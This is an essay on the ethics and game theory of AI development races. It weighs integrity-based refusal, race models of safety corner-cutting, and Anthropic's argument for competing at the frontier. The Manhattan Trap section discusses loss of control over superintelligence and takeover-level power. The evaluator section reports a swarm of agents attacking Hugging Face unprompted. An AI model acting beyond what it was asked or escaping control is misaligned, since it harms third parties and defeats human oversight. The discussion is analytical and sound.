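The hardest case is a refuser whose replacement would be reckless. George's replacement was only keener, and Williams still thought it wrong to say that George should take the job. Suppose instead that the head of testing at an AI company is sure her successor would skip the tests of whether a model can help people make biological weapons. If she leaves, she is no longer complicit, but everyone else is in more danger. It seems that everyone could follow a rule that lets people stay when their successor would be reckless, provided they judge their successors honestly.

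George might also consider taking the job and doing it badly. Glover discusses a weapons scientist who plans to work as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover warns that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of life, and that a scientist disgusted with himself may lose the self-respect that moral behaviour depends on. These are bad consequences, so George would have to count them before accepting even if he were a utilitarian.

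### Clean hands

Glover names the idea behind many refusals after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. A strict consequentialist objects that people who follow this principle put their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. Glover illustrates the objection with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which God lets a wicked old woman's guardian angel pull her out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers. It breaks, and she falls back into the lake.

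Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, collected in *Moral Luck* (1981). He argues that moral self-indulgence is a particular kind of motive, so a person isn't guilty of it merely for refusing to do what would have the best results. A generous person thinks about what someone needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about being generous. A utilitarian can have the same fault. Williams imagines a man who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons someone who depends on him, but mainly cares about being the sort of person who cares.

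On this account, people show integrity when they act on what they care about most deeply. They are thinking about that thing, so integrity is not itself their motive. Someone who says "not through me" also has a motive that the phrase leaves out, which may be fear or pride but may also be a hatred of cruelty. An engineer is therefore not self-indulgent if she refuses because a model might help someone start an epidemic, but she probably is if she refuses mainly to be known as a person of principle. That motive is less likely if refusing requires a sacrifice.

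The charge can also apply to builders. Executives who see themselves as the only people responsible enough to develop powerful AI may be protecting that self-image when they decide that their company has to keep competing.

Williams's reply deals with the accusation about motives, but Glover also objects that people can set aside a moral feeling without losing their integrity. Someone may feel revulsion at experiments on animals, then consider what medicine gains from them and decide the reaction was excessive. Glover adds that it is hard to tell moral feelings from mere habit, as with an atheist who still feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday morning. Williams answers that the atheist wants to be rid of the guilt altogether, while someone like Jim still believes it is right to hate killing, and the utilitarian wants him to believe it.

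Glover also thinks that people confuse admiring someone with agreeing with them. If Jim refused and said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we would see a good trait that had too strong a hold on him. If he said he had read an article by Bernard Williams and must preserve his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, the story of the onion would apply. Williams replies that if we want people to have such traits, we must accept that they will sometimes act against the general welfare. It is then unclear what calling the action wrong adds, since we don't wish the person had been brought up differently.

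This reply is persuasive about someone holding a gun with a prisoner in front of him. It is less so about a company that can spend months deciding whether to pretrain a model, because its executives should be able to think about the consequences.

### When refusing makes matters worse

All of these reasons still apply if refusing changes nothing. They don't have to be very strong either, because the main reasons left to take the job are the salary and whatever the engineer would do with it. An engineer who sincerely thinks a project is wrong then has sufficient reason to refuse, unless the money would do a great deal of good or their family is as badly off as George's.

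Integrity is a weaker reason to refuse if refusing makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's withdrawal would raise the probability of a disaster that kills all eight billion people from 5% to 6%, which is an expected 80 million additional deaths. If nineteen lives are probably enough to outweigh Jim's integrity, it is hard to see how the integrity of a company's founders could outweigh 80 million.

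Williams's conditions make the example less decisive than it looks. He discusses cases in which refusing will, beyond reasonable doubt, lead to the worse result, and he accepts that the more horrible an action is, the more probable its benefits must be. A company cannot be nearly so sure that its withdrawal would increase the risk. But Williams also calls it a "cop-out" to insist that such predictions are always too doubtful to act on. If a company had good enough evidence that a reckless rival would take its place, it would have to stop refusing to build.

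Individual engineers are in a different position because they usually can't tell whether refusing would raise or lower the probability of catastrophe. A less careful replacement may also be less talented, and slow the company down. If replacing one engineer changed the probability by only one in ten million, that would still amount to 800 expected deaths, far more than in Jim's case, so if the number of lives at stake were all that mattered, integrity would hardly ever count in AI. But when the engineer doesn't know even the direction of the effect, the choice is much closer to one in which refusing changes nothing, and the engineer can reasonably make it on grounds of integrity.

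The reasons don't all weaken in the same way. Someone convinced that refusing would lead to millions of deaths can hardly endorse refusing, so Korsgaard's argument may become a reason to build. The universalising argument may too, since few people would want everyone to follow a rule of withdrawing even when that makes a disaster more likely. A company that builds for good reasons is still complicit in whatever harm its model does, though on Lepora and Goodin's account this can be justified. Its staff may also still have to sacrifice their integrity.

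Political philosophers call a related problem "dirty hands". In *Political Action* (1973), Walzer asked whether a person can face a choice between two wrongs, such as breaking an important moral principle or allowing a disaster. Williams treats politicians separately from George and Jim, because citizens trust politicians to achieve results that may require such acts. The head of an AI company has no such mandate from the public. If building is a case of dirty hands, the company may be right to go ahead and still owe the people it harms an explanation, and perhaps compensation. It could not dismiss them by saying that someone else would have harmed them anyway.

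## Why competition pushes developers to keep building

The replacement argument's forecast that competitors will build anyway can be self-fulfilling, since each developer may build only because it expects the others to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, helps explain when such expectations keep everyone building.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each choose either to restrain themselves or to build, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for a developer.

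| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 4 each |
| Only one builds | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 3 for the builder, 0 for the other |
| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both therefore build and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had refrained. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will refrain still does better by building.

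The stag hunt is named after a Jean-Jacques Rousseau story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. Here each developer prefers to restrain if the other does. If the other restrains with probability *p*, restraint has an expected value of 4*p* and building has an expected value of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Two developers that trust each other can both restrain and get 4 each, while two that don't will both build and get 1 each.

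People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, objects that they assume building is the better choice whatever the other side does.

### What decides which game it is

The incentive to build depends heavily on how badly a catastrophe would hurt the developer that caused it. Suppose that each model in the prisoner's dilemma has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which case both developers lose *L* instead of getting their usual payoffs. If neither builds, each still gets 3.

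| Loss in a catastrophe (*L*) | Building alone | Restraining alone | Both building | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.43 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 8 | 2.8 | −0.8 | −0.71 | Stag hunt |
| 12 | 2.4 | −1.2 | −1.47 | Restraint always pays |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when *L* rises above 6. When *L* is above 9, a developer does better by holding back even if its rival builds, because a second model would raise the risk from 10% to 19%.

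That last result no longer holds if the two models would fail in exactly the same circumstances. A developer whose rival is building then faces a 10% risk whether or not it builds, so *L* cancels out of the comparison and building is worth more however large *L* is. If *L* is 20, for instance, building is worth −1.1 and restraining is worth −2. Both developers would prefer that neither built, but each builds if it expects the other to.

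*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, and the size of the catastrophic risk doesn't affect their decision. One way out is for the winner to share its prize through a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. In the example with *L* at 20, a lone builder would have to share more than a quarter of its prize before its rival did better by holding back.

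*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to two states that either pause or race to superintelligence at a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, their choice depends on the cost of a catastrophe, how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain both are about what superintelligence would take. States have the most reason to race when they are nearly level, and pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is small and when neither side is sure that a sprint would succeed.

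Their model also has an outcome that is possible only when the developers differ: the leader, which would probably win anyway, pauses for fear of a catastrophe, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. So a leader's willingness to stop may not be enough to end the race. Roussel and colleagues add that states act on the cost they perceive. They think this perceived cost is rising, but see limited room for a moratorium at present.

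### Cutting corners to win

Developers also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

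A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* equals 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With five teams, full enmity and *μ* = 2, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

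Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too. But more teams can make it less likely when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams but 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

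More surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows, which is the gap to the second team divided by *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. This is worrying because three companies in the AI industry trade the lead within weeks, and independent testers publish their scores.

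If one of five teams refuses to take part, the chance of disaster in the model's simplest case falls from 60% to 50%, because the remaining four cut fewer corners. This supports the suggestion that a company's withdrawal might lead its rivals to hurry less. But the teams in the model differ only in capability, so it doesn't cover the case where the most careful team leaves.

### One optimist is enough

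Developers may build too much even if none of them cares about winning. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who want only the common good, any one of whom could take a step that affects everybody. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky. One scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

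If building a model is a mistake, someone will still build it unless every developer recognises the mistake. When *N* developers each have an independent chance *p* of misjudging it, the chance that at least one builds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For six developers with a 20% chance each, this is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If one of the six has ruled out building, it is still 67%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the six judge independently. If they all read the same evidence and always reached the same verdict, the chance would be only 20%. The real figure for frontier developers is presumably between 20% and the figure for independent judgments. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that the step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, but a developer that considers itself unusually careful would disagree.

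The number of people who might act is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the unilateralist's curse to AI and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to pretrain a frontier model, so the number that matters is probably much closer to six than to 72.

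Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Each person could ask what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In their example with four people, each should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. The group could also hold a majority vote, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who gave up that ability because they thought the step was wrong. A vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who had refused to build frontier models.

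Scientists have sometimes held back together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. However, the curse also works in reverse, because one person who misjudges a plan that needs everybody's participation can spoil it. An agreement not to build is therefore vulnerable to a single developer that thinks it is a bad idea.

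Some people think we should be glad of those who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably would not have, and they concede that universal conformity might not have improved history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The concession is a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but it is less reassuring about superintelligence, because people survived the mistakes of past dissidents and could correct them.

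### What makes cooperation easier

Three researchers then at OpenAI asked what would help companies out of such traps. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, count a company as cooperating if it keeps up an acceptable level of work on safety, security and social impact. It can go on competing in other ways, so they ask for less than refusal. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely:

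- High trust: each company is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- Shared upside: everyone gains more if all cooperate.
- Low exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- Low advantage: a company gains less by taking advantage of the others' cooperation.
- Shared downside: everyone does worse if nobody cooperates.

The stag hunt shows how the last four affect the trust a developer needs. Any one of these changes lowers the required probability that the other developer will show restraint from one half to one third: raising the payoff for shared restraint from 4 to 5, raising the lone restrainer's payoff from 0 to 0.5, cutting the lone builder's from 3 to 2, or cutting the payoff when both build from 1 to 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust can't help until someone changes the payoffs. A fine of more than 1 for building alone would be enough.

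Askell and colleagues explain why drug companies don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even though they also profit from being early. Regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. These pressures are weaker in AI, partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes making frontier companies insure against catastrophic risks. Insurers would then demand minimum precautions, which would reduce the advantage of being careless.

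The advantage of being first may also be smaller than companies think. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the American leaders, which is consistent with that research. A company that could catch up quickly after a pause would have less reason to fear pausing.

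Repeated dealings help too, because rivals may punish a company later if it cheats today. That threat is weaker if progress is sudden. If AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, the first company with such systems might gain so large a lead that its rivals never get a chance to punish it.

### Is winning worth anything?

Some critics think these models overstate what the winner gains. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), the researcher Katja Grace considers people who fear a machine that would take over the world and respond by trying to build a safer one first. She argues that trying to prevent such machines altogether, at least while their danger is unclear, is a "basic and obvious thing worthy of at least consideration". In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, published in 2023, she argues that one side can win an ordinary arms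 race, but that the AI itself may win this one.

If she is right, the payoff of 4 for building alone isn't real, and developers that understand this are in a stag hunt or better. But the race can continue if even one developer disagrees with her. A developer that thinks the danger is slight still sees the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and builds whatever the others do. A more worried rival that sees a stag hunt then does better to build too. Persuading most developers could therefore change very little until someone persuades or restrains the last one.

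In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the usual assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that on these assumptions the race defeats its own purpose in three ways.

1. War. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project's data centres before they succeed.
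2. Loss of control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. Such an advantage would require very rapid progress, which is when control is hardest, and a race leaves less time to work on it.
3. Concentrated power. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

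They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each side gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a side racing alone gets 2 and a side restraining alone gets 0, though their table swaps these two values. With the text's values, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side will restrain itself is greater than one in nine, so inspectors wouldn't need to catch every violation.

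Another of their examples shows that a state may race even if it doubts its rival will build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if American restraint would lower the chance of China building to below 10%, the same reasoning favours holding back. The argument for racing therefore depends on how much one side's restraint affects whether the other builds.

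Katzke and Futerman admit that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors would struggle to tell military from civilian uses without seeing much that states want to hide. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out because it would need the largest data centres. That seems optimistic, because companies also use such data centres for commercial models. Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies less well to companies, which can race for revenue without believing that anyone will gain a decisive military advantage.

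Even a developer whose only goal is a safe result has reason to avoid a race, because racing to do safety research with the best models leaves less time to do it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if each generation of AI is replaced twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before a more capable one arrives.

### Races that unfold over time

In the simple games, developers choose once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

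The result depends on the effective hazard, a summary measure of how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing all the time isn't stable, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both racing and a safe pace are stable. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

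At a hazard of 0.9 in this example, both firms would prefer the safe pace. But a leader that slows down until a determined racer catches up, and then races again, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start, but still a loss. The firms can keep to the safe pace if each threatens to race forever once the other abandons it, which is a harsh form of conditional restraint.

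Secrecy weakens this threat. If a firm can hide new models until it releases them, it can build up a lead before its rival notices, so Fudenberg and Koh favour letting outside evaluators monitor progress inside companies. Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't punish each other, so a team can use what it knows about its rivals only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Openness is more useful to companies that can respond to each other, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing tends to promote secrecy.

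*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with coordination among three laboratories as they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that laboratories that race take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the laboratories would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. The comparison shows how much coordination could matter in that scenario, not how dangerous AI is.

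Laboratories in Gan's model race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and each wants to win the commercial prize. Removing the prize first would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk, though the share is 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would reduce the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because the laboratories would still be racing.

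Gan also finds that if one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. So refusing to race has some effect, but much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan doesn't expect the voluntary safety accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 to slow anybody down, because it sets no limit on speed.

People don't always behave as such models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

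The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but the players didn't. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The opponent's behavior mattered most. In the full statistical models, the odds of an unsafe move were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests, because race position on its own had a significant effect in only one of the two models. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Because each player risked only their own winnings, the experiment shows how people respond to a rival but not how they weigh a danger to everyone.

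### Investors, customers, staff and governments

Gan assumes that a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months even if it pauses its research. But real laboratories have to persuade someone to pay for the chips. Investors who expected a share of the leading AI company may put their money into a rival that hasn't paused, and a laboratory that resumes after a year could have too little computing power to catch up. Pausing would then put it at a greater disadvantage than in Gan's model.

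Customers add to the pressure because most of them can't tell how safe a model is. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't inspect the software that flies the plane. People won't pay more for safety they can't see, so a careful company may lose sales to a faster one.

Staff can push a company to keep building or to slow down. Skilled researchers are scarce, and executives fear falling behind because a company that is ahead can hire them before its rivals do. But staff also care about what they build, and Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement on slowing frontier AI development from 1,386 employees of frontier companies. Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. An executive who assumes that every rival is ruthless has a reason to be ruthless too.

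A government could remove much of this pressure by imposing the same limits on every company in its territory, but governments have rivals too. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. In October 2025 thousands of people, including well-known AI researchers, called for a ban on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues recount. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify. As long as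 it does, companies that ask their government for a common limit will get the same answer they give their own staff, that rivals would build the technology anyway.

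## The argument that careful developers should compete

Some people who think the race is dangerous have joined it deliberately. They argue that a careful company does more good by competing than by staying out. This is a stronger claim than the replacement argument, which concludes only that there is no reason to refuse. Anthropic's version of the case has four premises:

Premise 1: Others will build powerful AI whether or not we do.

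Premise 2: How dangerous it turns out to be depends on who leads and how they build it.

Premise 3: Only a developer at or near the frontier can do the most relevant safety research, change its rivals' practices and get governments to listen.

Premise 4: A careful developer does more good in these ways than it does harm by adding to the race.

Conclusion: A careful developer should take part.

### Anthropic's case

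Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" in a passage quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why it might help for careful developers to compete. He thinks the chance that building AI leads to disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so it is a mistake to treat that chance as fixed.

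Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states. He also thinks building it too quickly is reckless, and describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between the two.

The claim that safety research has to happen at the frontier goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which offers four reasons:

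- The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a human judge decide who is right.
- Researchers need to know how the safety of models changes as they grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence.

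Anthropic added that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because research such as interpretability requires models of one's own.

As for governments, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass laws in California and New York that make developers disclose their safety procedures, and that its peers have since moved towards its positions. He also thinks one of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos Preview, did much to convince policymakers that the danger was real, because it was so good at finding security flaws. This is awkward support for Premise 3, since the evidence for Anthropic's warning was a dangerous model that Anthropic itself had built.

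### The race to the top

Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", by which he means showing that responsible practices are compatible with success, so that competition pushes other companies to adopt them, rather than hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Rivals can use safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. Anthropic's public risk reports also help outsiders oversee the industry.

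Amodei is most specific about recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. His account is plausible, but he names no practice, company or date, so outsiders can't check it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the approach but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get a job at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

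Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that a company behind the leader can still have some influence.

### What rivals have copied

Safety thresholds are the oldest example. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It published such a policy that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order is consistent with a race to the top, but the evaluators who later became METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were urging the whole industry to adopt the same idea, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Anthropic has since changed its own pledge to pause.

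Embedded evaluators are a clearer case. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no commitment. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

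However, evaluators had some access before the pledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, because a swarm of its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. By December, thezvi thought the laboratories were not giving evaluators everything they had promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

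There is fair evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. But OpenAI's promise about evaluators required it to give up some privacy without slowing it down, and it is much less clear that rivals would copy a practice that made them slower.

Governments have been similarly selective. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's development. But Amodei says the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House later that month recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

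### Is the frontier the only place to do this?

A person can get governments to listen without building a frontier model. In an open letter on the news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) mentions that he briefed the United Nations Security Council on recent AI incidents, and that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to his non-profit, LawZero. Bengio was already famous, so most people who left frontier development could not expect the same reception, but his case shows that Premise 3 is too strong as stated.

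The claim about research has weakened since 2023. Anyone with enough computing power can now inspect and retrain an open-weight model that is about three months behind the best public ones. Outsiders still lack access to unreleased models and to the training process. Those may be the most important things to study, but METR's staff have examined some of them without building a model. Such access depends on the companies' permission, though a law could require them to grant it.

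### Speeding up the others

Anthropic's founders had sped up the field before, partly for safety. Several of them helped discover scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data, and the same team then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Anthropic says in a footnote that one motive was to build AI that could read and write, since researchers could more easily experiment on human values with such a system. Other companies also learned from GPT-3 what a larger model could do.

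Anthropic tried to limit how much it added to competitive pressure. It generally does not publish research that makes models more capable, and it kept the first Claude off the market in 2022. But a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. It later released models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Even if Anthropic made no written promise, a company that trails the leaders puts less pressure on them than one that sets records, as Anthropic now does.

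thezvi objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, to superintelligence and to the top, and draws other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the trade is a poor one, especially as Amodei concedes that a company can race to the top from second place.

Whether the trade is good depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of preparation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and that a careful company's entry makes dangerous models arrive six months sooner. The company's research and influence would then have to lower the chance by more than 1.2 points for its entry to reduce the risk overall.

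Amodei's partial answer is that time used to be much less valuable. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers mostly lost time with models that could teach them little when development sped up early. But legislators lost time too, and they don't work faster when models improve. His answer also doesn't justify speeding up now, when he considers each extra month valuable.

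### METR's assessment

The best evidence on Anthropic's present speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, including scores for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. In the findings that thezvi quotes, they conclude that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

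Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so METR's public case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress per year at the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It guesses that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in the research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If so, this is an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, although at Anthropic they still mostly assist people.

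METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may overstate improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

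The finding is embarrassing for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress eight weeks earlier. It undermines any claim that the company was already keeping to a moderate pace. But it doesn't show that Anthropic made anyone else go faster, because it covers only one company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up was 1.4 times, instead of 1.9, when METR included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than the rest of the industry, but METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

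According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He took the study as an argument for giving evaluators access, which is a fair point about openness but doesn't address speed. Amodei's second essay comes closer to doing so, because it proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and describes first voluntary steps towards them.

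### Everyone is the careful one

Premise 2 gives a company a reason to compete only if it is more careful than the others. Bengio observes that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because it alone would deploy it morally. "I reject these arguments," he writes. He thinks none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China. He also says safety work inside the companies sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model, and is not slowing the race enough.

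A defender of Anthropic can accept nearly all of this. Even if every developer is inadequate, it matters which one leads if one would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another 10%. Bengio's objection is stronger as a warning about self-deception. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he grants that people have real reasons to stay at the companies.

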